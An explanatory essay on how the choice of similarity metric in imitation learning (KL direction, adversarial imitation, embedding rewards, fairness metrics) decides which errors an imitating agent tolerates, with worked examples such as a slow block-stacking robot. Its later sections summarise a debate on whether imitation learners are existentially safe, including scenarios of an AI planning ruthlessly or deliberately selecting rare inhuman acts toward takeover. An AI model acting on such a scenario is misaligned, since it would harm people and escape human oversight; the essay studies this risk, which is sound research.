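# How the choice of similarity metric sets an imitating agent's priorities

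## Rewarding an agent for resembling a demonstration

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill from recorded examples of someone else performing it. It suits tasks that people can do more easily than they can specify. For example, any competent driver can demonstrate good driving, but nobody has a satisfactory formula for it. In their survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues count ALVINN among the early successes. This 1988 neural network learned to steer a vehicle from camera images paired with a human driver's steering angles. Robot arms have since learned to tie knots in a related way, and chatbots learn to answer questions partly by reproducing answers that people wrote.

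Every such method needs a score for how closely the agent's behavior matches the example. This score is called the similarity metric, although several common ones are not metrics in the mathematical sense, because the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. The choice of score hardly matters if the agent can copy the example perfectly. Usually it can't, and the choice matters because the score determines how heavily training penalizes each kind of departure from the example.

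*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates four levels of imitation for robots with the example of a person making tea with a tea bag. After watching the person, a robot might repeat the same motions. If the tea bag is now in front of the robot instead of to its right, it might bring the cup and the tea bag to the same final state by a different route. If there is no tea in the kitchen, it might mix matcha powder into hot water, which serves the same purpose.

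Which of these copies is closest depends on what the score measures, and the recording alone doesn't settle that. If the score tracks the path of the hand, repeating the motions wins and the matcha is barely a copy. If it tracks where the objects end up, taking a different route isn't penalized. If it tracks whether the person gets something like tea to drink, the matcha does as well as the others, and a robot that faithfully repeats the motions after the tea bag has moved comes last because it has steeped nothing. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that, across the field, some tasks require the precise trajectory and others only a similar result, and that this difference determines the objective the designer should optimize.

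### The vocabulary of resemblance

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. A demonstration is a recorded example of behavior that the agent should come to resemble, typically a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them. A feature map, $\phi$, turns behavior into the quantities that the method compares and discards everything else. With these in hand, Osa and colleagues write the general problem as

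$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} D\big(q(\phi),\, p(\phi)\big),$$

where $q$ is the distribution of features that the demonstrator's behavior produces, $p$ is the distribution that the learner's produces, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. Whatever $\phi$ drops, $D$ cannot register. If $\phi$ keeps only the final positions of the objects, a careful pour and a reckless one score the same, provided that the cup ends up full and in the right place.

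When $D$ compares probability distributions, it is a divergence: a number that is zero if the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. The most common is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

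Forward KL averages over the demonstrator's behavior, so it heavily penalizes a learner for failing to do something the demonstrator often did. Because reverse KL averages over the learner's behavior instead, its heavy penalties are for doing things the demonstrator would hardly ever do.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) show what this asymmetry can lead to in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. Their demonstrators steer around a tree, passing it on the left and on the right equally often. The learner's policy is a single bell curve of fixed width, which cannot represent two separate habits. To see the conflict in a similar case, suppose that of 100 recorded drives, 49 pass on the left, 49 pass on the right and 2 hit the tree, and that the learner can adopt only one of two policies.

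| Feasible policy | Left | Hits the tree | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the left | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Spreads across the middle | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Lower values mean a closer match to the demonstration. The policy that hits the tree in two drives out of five is the better imitation under forward KL, while the one that always, or nearly always, goes left is better under reverse KL. Both columns compare the same policies with the same drives, so the ranking changes only because the direction of the divergence does.

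Ke and colleagues conclude that reverse KL is the right choice for problems like this one, where one good way around the tree is enough. An agent trained with it drops the demonstrators' other route, which is harmless here but might not be for a system meant to reproduce the range of ways people speak.

A learner that could match the demonstrators exactly would score zero on both measures, so the measures would not conflict. Ordinary limitations can prevent an exact match. Osa and colleagues mention that a humanoid robot may be physically unable to perform a motion captured from a human. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give as examples a model with too little capacity for a complex distribution and a weak model that learns from a powerful one.

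### Three families of method

Behavioral cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction. The designer collects pairs of situation and action from the demonstrations and trains the policy to predict the action:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

This is the log loss, and minimizing it amounts to minimizing forward KL between the demonstrator's actions and the learner's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator visited. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, designers often use squared error instead, $\sum \lVert a - \pi_\theta(s)\rVert^2$. Osa and colleagues derive it from the log loss by assuming that actions scatter around the policy's output in a bell curve of fixed width. So squared error has the same problem with the tree. If half the drivers steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right, the error is smallest at zero degrees, which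 is straight ahead.

Supervised fine-tuning of language models belongs to this family. Developers show a pretrained model a set of prompts with good answers and raise the probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of those answers. Rohatgi and colleagues explain how next-token prediction in general fits this family. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and taking the action means appending it to the text. The training objective is then exactly the log loss above. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), this kind of fine-tuning is widely used as the first stage of the pipelines that align language models.

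*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning is more than imitation. It proves that the fine-tuning objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a technique for inferring what a demonstrator was trying to maximize, and that a fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward for every token. The paper then uses that reward to improve the model further. This result changes how the trained model can be interpreted, but the model was still trained with the log loss, so the measure of similarity to the demonstration is the same.

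Adversarial imitation leaves much of the metric to a second network. A discriminator $D(s,a)$ learns to estimate the probability that a given situation and action came from the demonstrator, while the policy learns to fool it:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))].$$

Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the method, usually shortened to GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. (Their discriminator has the opposite labels, and they add an optional term that favors randomness in the policy.) Training alternates between running the current policy to update the discriminator and adjusting the policy toward behavior that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. With a perfect discriminator, the policy ends up minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) point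 out in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that cloning only checks whether the agent acts like the demonstrator in the demonstrator's situations, while GAIL also checks whether the agent gets into the same situations.

Embedding-based rewards rely on a neural network, often one trained earlier for some other purpose, that converts an image or a stretch of behavior into a vector. The agent earns more the closer its vector lies to those of a demonstration or a goal. In the version that *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes, $z$ is the vector for the robot's current view and $u$ runs over the $k$ nearest vectors from successful attempts:

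$$r = \exp(-d/\tau), \qquad d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{u} \lVert z - u \rVert^2.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how fast the reward falls off with distance. A small value rewards only near-matches. Other variants use the negative distance, or an average of the distance's logarithm.

### Where the choice enters

In all three families, the designer either chooses or accepts defaults for what the method compares, how it weights the differences, and how it adds them up over time and across cases.

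The feature map determines what the method compares. With an embedding-based reward, that map is a neural network, and nobody has listed which aspects of a scene it keeps. *DistAL* (2026), a method that rewards a robot for staying near its training data, states that the choice of encoder determines the space in which the distance is calculated. In adversarial imitation, the discriminator can penalize only differences that appear in its inputs, so it can penalize a difference in grip force only if grip force is one of them. The same choice arises without a neural network when robots move blocks about a table, since one can compare where a block ends up or how far it moved. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, note that when the blocks start from different positions, no imitation can satisfy every such comparison at once.

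The choice of units often determines how much each variable counts. Suppose a robot leaves a cup 5 centimeters from the demonstrated spot with its gripper turned 5 degrees too far. Squared error in meters and degrees is 0.0025 for the position and 25 for the angle, so the angle counts ten thousand times as much. If the designer records the angle in radians, its squared error drops to about 0.0076, roughly three times the position's. Practitioners usually rescale their variables to avoid accidental imbalances of this size, but any rescaling still sets how many degrees of error count the same as a centimeter. Osa and colleagues give a formula with explicit weights, for use when the appropriate weights are known, and leaving the weights out is equivalent to setting them all to one.

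The shape of the penalty also weights the errors. Minimizing squared error gives the mean of the demonstrations, while minimizing absolute error gives the median. If six out of ten drivers steer 20 degrees left around a tree and four steer 20 degrees right, the median is 20 degrees left, which clears the tree, and the mean is 4 degrees left, which probably doesn't.

How the losses are added up also affects the agent's priorities. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) gives a generic objective that sums a loss over every recorded state of every demonstration. In a tea-making demonstration recorded at ten frames a second, three minutes of waiting for the tea to steep fill 1,800 frames, and five seconds of pouring boiling water fill 50, so standing still carries 36 times the weight of pouring. Similarly, a situation that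 makes up one demonstration in a thousand contributes about a thousandth of the loss, however much depends on it. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* instead scores only the end of an attempt, with the option of taking the lowest score over a short window so that a momentary visual match doesn't count.

When a language model's loss is a plain sum over tokens, the wording around an answer can count for more than the answer itself. Suppose the demonstrated answer to a medical question is "No", followed by forty tokens of courteous explanation. A model that gives "No" a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69 on that token. If it gives each of the other forty a probability of 0.9, it incurs about 0.11 on each and 4.2 in total, six times the loss on "No". *RASFT* (2026) makes a related criticism of standard fine-tuning, which imitates an expert's worked solution uniformly, token by token, although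 that solution is only one of many possible paths. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, says that a few thousand such examples teach a model the format, phrasing and shape of a good answer. These are mostly surface form, features that could change without changing the purpose of the demonstration. *What Broke & Why* still recommends fine-tuning on demonstrations, because the practitioners' own model had to learn the form of the task before any other training could work.

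### When a metric hides a value judgment

A similarity metric contains a hidden value judgment only when another available metric would rank the feasible behaviors differently, people have reasons to care which ranking the training uses, and whoever built the system treated the choice as a technical default. If the agent can copy the demonstrator exactly, reasonable metrics agree on the best behavior, so there is no value judgment to make. There is also none if two metrics disagree only about whether a robot passes a tree on the left or the right, because people have no reason to care which side it takes.

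The last condition concerns how the choice came about, and "hidden" does not imply that anyone meant to conceal it. Forward KL is a good example. Osa and colleagues explain that one can minimize it from the demonstrations alone, by maximizing likelihood. Reverse KL requires the demonstrator's own action probabilities, which are hard to obtain, and in 2018 they knew of no imitation method that minimized it exactly. Much of the appeal of forward KL was therefore that people could compute it. Likelihood training also settles a separate question, whether it is worse to omit something the demonstrator does or to add something the demonstrator would never do, even if nobody considered it.

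By the same definition, Ke and colleagues make their value judgment openly. They say which failure they consider worse and pick the divergence to match. Letting an algorithm choose the divergence only partly avoids this judgment. *f-GAIL* (2020) replaces the fixed divergence of earlier adversarial methods with one learned from the demonstrations, but it learns within a family of divergences that its designers selected, and the demonstrations don't record which failures the demonstrator would have minded most. *DistAL* goes further by testing against outcomes. It compares several encoders, keeps the one that gives the best results, and justifies its distance by how well that distance predicts that the robot will fail. Readers can inspect and dispute this justification, starting with what was counted as a failure.

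## Arguments that similarity needs priorities

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if you list everything that is true of each of two things and count what the lists share, the count is the same for any two different things. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it makes an ugly duckling and a swan exactly as similar as two different swans. A designer who counts this way to avoid favoring any feature will therefore find every pair of different behaviors equally similar.

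### Counting what two attempts have in common

Suppose a robot is learning to stack blocks, and an observer notes whether each attempt was fast and whether the tower stood at the end. That gives four kinds of attempt: a fast tower, a slow tower, a fast collapse and a slow collapse. A predicate is anything the observer can say about an attempt from those notes. It can be true or false of each of the four kinds, so there are $2^4 = 16$ predicates. Some are simple, like "slow", and others are clumsy, like "a fast tower or a slow collapse". They include one that is true of every attempt and one that is true of none.

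Say the demonstration is a fast tower.

| Imitation | Predicates it shares with a fast tower |
|---|---|
| Slow tower | "stands"; "stands or is fast"; "stands or is slow"; the predicate true of everything |
| Slow collapse | "is a fast tower or a slow collapse"; "is fast or collapses"; "stands or is slow"; the predicate true of everything |

Both imitations share four predicates with the demonstration, and so does a fast collapse. For any number $n$ of kinds, every pair of different kinds shares the same number of predicates. A predicate shared by two kinds must include both and can include or omit each of the other $n-2$, so each pair shares $2^{n-2}$ predicates. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures the degree of resemblance by dividing the number of shared predicates by the number true of at least one of the pair. Here the degree is 4 out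 of 12, or one third, for every pair of different kinds.

Blumson shows that several systematic ways of throwing out the contrived predicates fail. Dropping the predicates that are true of nothing leaves every pair's similarity at one third, since no attempt satisfied those anyway. Keeping only the most specific predicates, such as "fast tower", puts every pair at zero, because each attempt then satisfies exactly one. The philosopher David Armstrong's influential theory allows properties built with "and" but rules out those built with "or" or "not". It also leaves each thing with a single property, so no two different things resemble each other at all.

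Keeping only "fast" and "stands" gives a sensible answer, because the slow tower shares one of these properties with the demonstration and the slow collapse shares neither. But the answer depends on the choice of those two properties. We could instead describe each attempt by whether it is fast and whether it is "matched", meaning that it is either a fast tower or a slow collapse. This description carries exactly the same information as the original, but now the slow collapse shares a property with the demonstration and the slow tower shares none. "Matched" is a silly property to care about, but logic alone can't show that. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe classed his theorem with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the made-up color word "grue", which applies to things examined before some date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. He saw both as examples of a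 relativity that comes from logic and language.

Blumson concludes that resemblance depends on shared properties weighted by how much each one matters. Picking a short list of properties is a special case in which the listed properties have a weight of one and all others have zero. Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Goodman took them to reflect what is important to somebody, whereas David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. If Lewis is right, there may be a fact about which attempt most resembles a fast tower, but that fact wouldn't help a robot's designer much. Lewis's examples of the most natural properties come from fundamental physics, such as charge and mass, and an owner who wants a tower has no reason to prefer the imitation that best matches one in those properties.

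The theorem has limited bearing on practice, because no imitation method counts all predicates, and an ordinary loss on joint angles or tokens has weights built in. But the theorem does rule out defending such a loss on the grounds that it measures plain similarity and so involves no priorities.

Goodman applied a similar argument to behavior in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He writes that someone told to do again what they just did may fairly ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same dance movement. Two throws of a tennis ball against a barn door can involve quite different muscle movements and still be repetitions of one act. In his view, they are repetitions because of how people classify actions, which varies with their purposes.

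The weights can also change quickly. Goodman describes luggage at an airport, where a bystander may notice shape and color, while the pilot cares mostly about weight and the owner about where the bag is going. He also imagines three glasses, two with colorless liquid and one with bright red liquid. The two colorless ones look most alike, but one holds water and the other hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group it with the plain water.

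From this he drew the harsher conclusion that mentioning similarity adds nothing once somebody has said what it consists in. Calling two things similar in being red just means that both are red. For imitation this is partly right. A designer who could state everything that mattered about a task could reward it directly and would need no demonstrations. In practice designers can usually state a few things, such as that the tower must stand, and they rely on demonstrations for the rest, such as how hard to grip a block.

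### A metric that people argue about openly

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have the same problem with people in place of behaviors, and they have debated it in public for more than a decade. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, set out to make precise the principle that a decision system should treat similar people similarly. Their system $M$ assigns each person a probability for each possible outcome. If $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two people and $D$ the distance between their outcome probabilities, the system is fair when

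$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x,y)$$

for every pair. In other words, two people's chances may differ by no more than the people do.

Whether a system counts as fair then depends on $d$. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom comes from a less wealthy family. The metric leaves out wealth and puts them 0.01 apart. A system that gives one a 90% chance of admission and the other 70% counts as unfair, because their chances differ by 0.2. If the metric had included wealth and put the applicants 0.3 apart, the same decision would have counted as fair. A metric that included so many features that no two applicants were close would permit almost any decision.

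Dwork and colleagues openly acknowledge this. They write that the metric should ideally capture who is truly similar for the task, or failing that, society's best approximation. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be "public and open to discussion and continual refinement". They also point out that colleges, advertisers and lenders already use such metrics, often implicitly, and call for these to be made public. The loss function has much the same role when a robot or chatbot is trained on demonstrations, but few people who train them this way have published theirs as a statement of what matters.

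Critics replied that openness doesn't make the metric available. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and context-dependent theories of what it is, and criticizes papers on individual fairness for often playing this down. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes building the metric from the judgments of a fair-minded human arbiter, who compares people with a few representative individuals to keep the number of questions manageable. Fleisher objects that such judgments contain systematic biases. Asking more arbiters averages out random errors, but not errors that most of them share.

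His more basic objection is circularity. To decide that family wealth is irrelevant to admission, somebody must already have judged that considering it would be unfair, so the metric $d$ can't define fairness. This is less of a problem for a designer who only wants the agent to respect a judgment made beforehand, because the metric then only has to record that judgment correctly.

Perhaps the weights needn't be moral. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) notes that metrics such as credit scores and insurance risk scores arise naturally in some settings. A lender could treat two applicants as similar when the data suggest they are equally likely to repay, without asking which features deserve to count. Likewise, a designer could weight each feature of a robot's behavior by how well it predicts success at the task.

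Predictive weights work to the extent that people agree on what to predict. If everyone wants only a standing tower, experiments can show whether grip or speed matters more, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. If people disagree about the target, the weights are open to the same dispute. *What's fair about individual fairness*, a conference poster that presents Fleisher's argument, describes an admissions system meant to select successful students. Suppose that instructors at the university give one group of students lower grades for equal work. Membership in that group then predicts grades, and purely predictive weights will place its members far from equally able applicants outside the group. More data won't fix this, because the prediction is accurate.

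So a predictive metric moves the value judgment from the weights to the target. This is often an improvement, since outsiders can understand and contest the claim "we are predicting grades". But it doesn't settle how to weigh a second target against the first. If one way of stacking succeeds more often but also chips more blocks, someone still has to decide how many chipped blocks to accept for each additional tower. Fleisher suspects that some moral values can't be weighed against each other in this way, in which case no single distance could represent them.

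When the target is the demonstrator's own behavior, the designer might seem to have nothing to decide, because the agent predicts what the person would do and then does it.

### The robot that can only stack slowly

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examines the idea of an imitating agent, which he calls a copycat. He sees its appeal, since a copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, and this rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. But he worries that because machines and people have different abilities, most realistic systems will be unable to copy a person exactly in any rich domain.

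In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost identical to the person's failures. Its owner would presumably prefer that it stack the blocks slowly as often as it can. The table compares a robot that fails 5% of the time, like the person, with one that always fails. Lower values mean a closer match, except in the top row.

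| Measure | Always fails | Fails 5%, stacks slowly 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the same outcome as the person in a given trial | 5% | 0.25% |
| Reverse KL | $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.593 | 0.658 |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite |

The divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Reverse KL is infinite for the useful robot because the person never builds a slow tower. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is finite for both robots, but the failing robot is still closer to the person because everything it does is something the person sometimes does. Total variation, which is half the sum of the differences in probability, is the same for both robots because neither ever builds a fast tower, which the person does 95% of the time.

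Forward KL is infinite for both robots, since neither ever builds a fast tower. But trained models rarely assign anything a probability of exactly zero, so suppose that each robot builds a fast tower 1% of the time and that the useful one still fails in 5% of trials. Forward KL is then 4.18 for the failing robot and 4.33 for the useful one, so the failing robot again counts as slightly more similar to the person. Building slow towers doesn't reduce the log loss, because the person never built one.

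Christiano says that failing every time also makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person. This is true when a judge states probabilities and is scored logarithmically, as in adversarial imitation, which gives rise to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the judge instead just guesses "robot" or "person" after one trial, the guess is right 97.5% of the time against either robot, so the two are equally hard to distinguish this way.

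The measures in the table treat a slow tower and a fast tower as different outcomes, but optimal transport also accounts for how different they are. It compares two collections by matching their items so that the total penalty is as low as possible, using a penalty set for each pair, called the ground cost. Here that matching pairs the person's 95% of fast towers with whatever the robot does instead. The failing robot therefore scores 0.95 times the penalty for "failed instead of fast", and the useful robot scores 0.95 times the penalty for "slow instead of fast". The useful robot is rated more similar to the person only if the penalty for slowness is lower than the penalty for failure.

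Either the slow tower or the collapse can have the higher ground cost, depending on what the designer measures. If the ground cost is the difference in duration, a slow tower is 7 seconds off and a collapse that takes 2 seconds is 1 second off, so the best imitator's tower always collapses. If the ground cost is the number of blocks out of place at the end, it is zero for the slow tower. As with Watanabe's theorem, somebody has to decide how much speed matters compared with standing.

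A designer can also get a near miss by accident. Suppose the person's hand moves toward the tower at 10 centimeters per second and the robot's can move at only 3. With squared error on velocity, the loss is 49 if the robot moves at top speed and 100 if it stands still, so a cloned robot does best by heading the right way as fast as it can. It may well build the tower, just more slowly. The example therefore shows that an imitating robot may or may not collapse its tower, depending on the similarity metric, which the instruction "copy the person" doesn't specify.

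The example also exposes a conflict within the copycat idea. The robot that always fails satisfies the guarantee never to do anything the person wouldn't do, but people want the robot that stacks slowly, which violates it in 95% of trials. Christiano accepts this and concludes that we don't want such a guarantee. He considers maximizing some measure of success the sensible fallback, either by inferring the person's goal and pursuing it or by having a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior. But maximization has its own dangers, so he then looked for ways to repair imitation.

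### Changing the demonstration or the score

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the demonstrator adapt to the learner. As in adversarial imitation, an AI system called Arthur is trained against a discriminator, here another AI system called Eva. Arthur has no knowledge of the task and only tries to pass for Hugh, the human demonstrator. Unlike in ordinary adversarial imitation, Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, while always carrying out the task.

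In the block example, Eva would soon learn that fast towers come from Hugh, and Hugh would respond by taking ten seconds. He never fails on purpose, so Eva would now recognize Arthur by his collapses, and Arthur could fool her only by building towers that stand and take ten seconds. Hugh would show that standing matters more than speed by slowing down but still completing the tower, so nobody would have to write that priority down.

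Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. Eva may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. Trained against that rule, the AI player chases stars it can't get and may finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human by other means. Christiano proposes that the human inspect Eva's rule and stop collecting stars, so that Eva has to learn a different rule. He contrasts this with a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which assumes that the agent can pursue any reward of the relevant kind as well as the human can.

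The scheme works only if Eva can tell success from failure and Hugh understands her rule well enough to work around it, which gets difficult when the rule is more complex than "collects a star". Hugh and Arthur must also both be capable of doing the task in the same way. Christiano observes that if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the "intersection" of their abilities includes no way to move, although each of them can move. Finally, Hugh's refusals protect only what he thinks of as part of the task. He may drop anything else that distinguishes him from Arthur, such as a gentle grip, to make the imitation work.

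Christiano suspects that researchers already do something like this informally, by choosing tasks and techniques that their systems can reproduce. A person who demonstrates by driving the robot's own arm would have to stack the blocks slowly, which would largely remove the mismatch.

Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* keeps the same demonstrator but changes how the imitation is scored. It argues that copying every aspect equally well is wasteful, because people often care more about some aspects of an imitation than others.

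One of its suggestions is moment matching, which reproduces chosen averages of the person's behavior and lets everything else vary. If the person answers a question with a number, the system might draw its answer from a predicted bell curve, which preserves the mean and spread of the person's answers but little else. The curve can peak at an answer the person never gives, as with the drivers who pass a tree on either side. A more ambitious version models the person as pursuing some reward somewhat erratically, estimates that reward from their actions, and imitates them by pursuing it in the same way.

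The other suggestion is to add scores. A proper scoring rule gives a predictor its best expected score for stating the true probabilities. The sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper, so a designer can add a score for one important feature without changing what counts as perfect imitation. The added score affects only which imperfect imitation scores best.

In the blocks example, a small weight on the outcome can be enough to change the ranking. With the earlier 1% chance of a fast tower, the failing robot was ahead by 0.15 nats under forward KL. If we add a second score that measures only whether the tower stands, the useful robot's penalty on it is zero, because its towers stand in 95% of trials, exactly like the person's. The failing robot's penalty is 4.18. The useful robot moves ahead once the second score has about 4% of the weight of the first. A designer who included the outcome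 could therefore choose its weight carelessly and still get a robot that stacks blocks.

The Arbital page leaves open whether selective metrics are safe. Where the AI does the task differently from a human, it may be doing something dangerous, and a crude model of the person might lead it to take extreme actions that score well on the metric but that no person would take. The page calls for testing this in a realistic case.

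### Whether a good enough imitator needs priorities

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, was not persuaded by the blocks example. He replied to Christiano in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post that proposes using imitations of people to prevent the creation of dangerous AI. He argued that an imitator trained by good sequence prediction minimizes the KL divergence from the human policy to its own, which is forward KL. In his view, it could fail as the blocks robot does if it had too little data or a poor approximation method, but it would learn every human behavior it is able to learn. He called the complaint that we would rather have the robot just solve the task "just a wish for safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He thought meeting halfway was perhaps the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation.

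This does not answer the example itself. Under forward KL, the two robots tie at infinity or the failing one comes out slightly ahead, and the human does not stack blocks slowly. But Cohen's proposal shows why the example troubles him so little. He would put a group of people in a house with a computer, record what they type in response to what they see, and pick the most probable policy from a set "which includes the truth". Any machine can press any key, so typing involves no physical limit like the robot's slow arm. If one of the available policies matches the people exactly, enough data will lead the learner to it, whereas no policy available to the blocks robot matches the human exactly.

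Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a broader argument from the same premise. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to distinguish from one, "whereas an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well". They don't extend this claim to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous because such agents are trained for competence rather than human likeness.

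Much of their paper rebuts scenarios in which imitation could go badly wrong. David Krueger, for example, suggested that "accomplish this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish it as a human would", so a learner might pick up the simpler one and plan with superhuman ruthlessness. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all of its data. They argue that humans never seize the world's resources to make sure they achieve a goal, and that a model advanced enough to plan that way should be able to detect the difference. In the forum discussion, Krueger had described a neural network that learns to plan first and learns the human limits on planning only later, with a dangerous interval in between.

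Another participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* raised a difficulty that concerns the similarity metric. A sequence predictor has no obvious way to focus on the parts of a person that matter for safety, such as their values, and could use much of its capacity on quirks like typical slips and chance associations. Cohen answered that moderate errors about values shouldn't make an imitator dangerous, because modeling a human as completely indifferent to human life would be an extreme error, which a good predictor doesn't make.

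The two sides disagree about whether an advanced imitator will come close to humans in every respect that matters. If it will, the choice of metric loses most of its importance, because the remaining candidates are all good copies. Christiano denies that realistic systems will come this close in rich domains. In his example, a robot is the best available copy by several measures but gets the most important respect completely wrong. That robot is useless but harmless. Christiano, Cohen and Hutter could all be right if imitators with limited abilities fail to be helpful far more often than they become dangerous.

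The safety claim depends heavily on what "well" means. An imitator might behave exactly like a human except that, one time in a thousand, it does something no human would do. Its forward KL is about 0.001 nats, which is very close to perfect, while its reverse KL is infinite. Over a million decisions, it would act inhumanly about a thousand times. If those acts are random slips, most will be harmless, and they would add up to a takeover only by an extraordinary coincidence. If something inside the system selects them for a purpose, a low average loss does little to show that the system is safe. Cohen and Hutter recognize this, and they spend most of their effort arguing that training on human behavior is unlikely to produce such a selector.

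## What the theorems guarantee, and for which goals

A strict divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If an agent can copy the demonstrator's policy exactly, doing so brings every strict divergence to zero, and any policy that behaves differently gives a higher value. All strict divergences therefore have the same minimizer, and with unlimited demonstrations the designer's choice among them makes no difference. Ghasemipour and colleagues began by asking why adversarial imitation did far better than cloning in practice when demonstrations were scarce, even though both should recover the demonstrator's policy exactly.

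The argument fails when data is scarce, because many policies fit a handful of recordings equally well but differ in situations the demonstrator never encountered, where cloning doesn't constrain them. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, comparing cloning with two adversarial methods, one for each direction of KL. With four demonstrations, the simulated cheetah scored -62 after cloning, 8,043 with reverse KL and 7,924 with forward KL. Cloning also uses forward KL, so the direction can't explain the difference. Most of the gain came from comparing the situations the agent gets into, as well as its actions there, with the demonstrator's.

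A feature map that discards information also breaks the argument, because the divergence between two different behaviors can then be zero. For example, a robot that patrols a circular track clockwise and one that patrols it counterclockwise spend equal time at every point, so a comparison of visited positions puts them at distance zero. Ke and colleagues prove more generally that, for f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation, comparing coarser quantities can lower the divergence but never raise it.

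Finally, the agent may be unable to match the demonstrator, either because it can't perform the same actions, as with a slow arm, or because it sees less. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) gives an example of the second case with four doors. One door opens with a long code and has a reward of 1 behind it. Of the other three, one has a reward of 2 and two have a penalty of 2, and their positions change every time. The demonstrator knows which door has the reward of 2 and opens it, but the three doors look the same to the agent. The paper proves that an agent trained with log loss learns the average of what the demonstrator does across situations the agent can't tell apart. The agent therefore opens one of the three doors at random and earns -2/3 on average. It doesn't learn to enter the code, which would earn 1, because the demonstrator never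 enters it.

Changing the divergence would not solve this student's problem. Under total variation, every way of choosing among the three doors scores equally well, and entering the code still scores worst. To solve it, the designer would have to compare something other than actions, such as the reward obtained.

### Matching averages

Some guarantees concern how well the agent serves the demonstrator's goal, and these can hold even if it behaves quite differently. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Nobody needs to know the weights. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected total of each feature under policy $\pi$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

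$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is just $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the agent's feature totals are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's totals $\mu_E$, then

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi) - w^*\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert w^*\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2 \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the weight vector has length at most 1. The agent therefore loses at most $\epsilon$ whatever the demonstrator's weights were.

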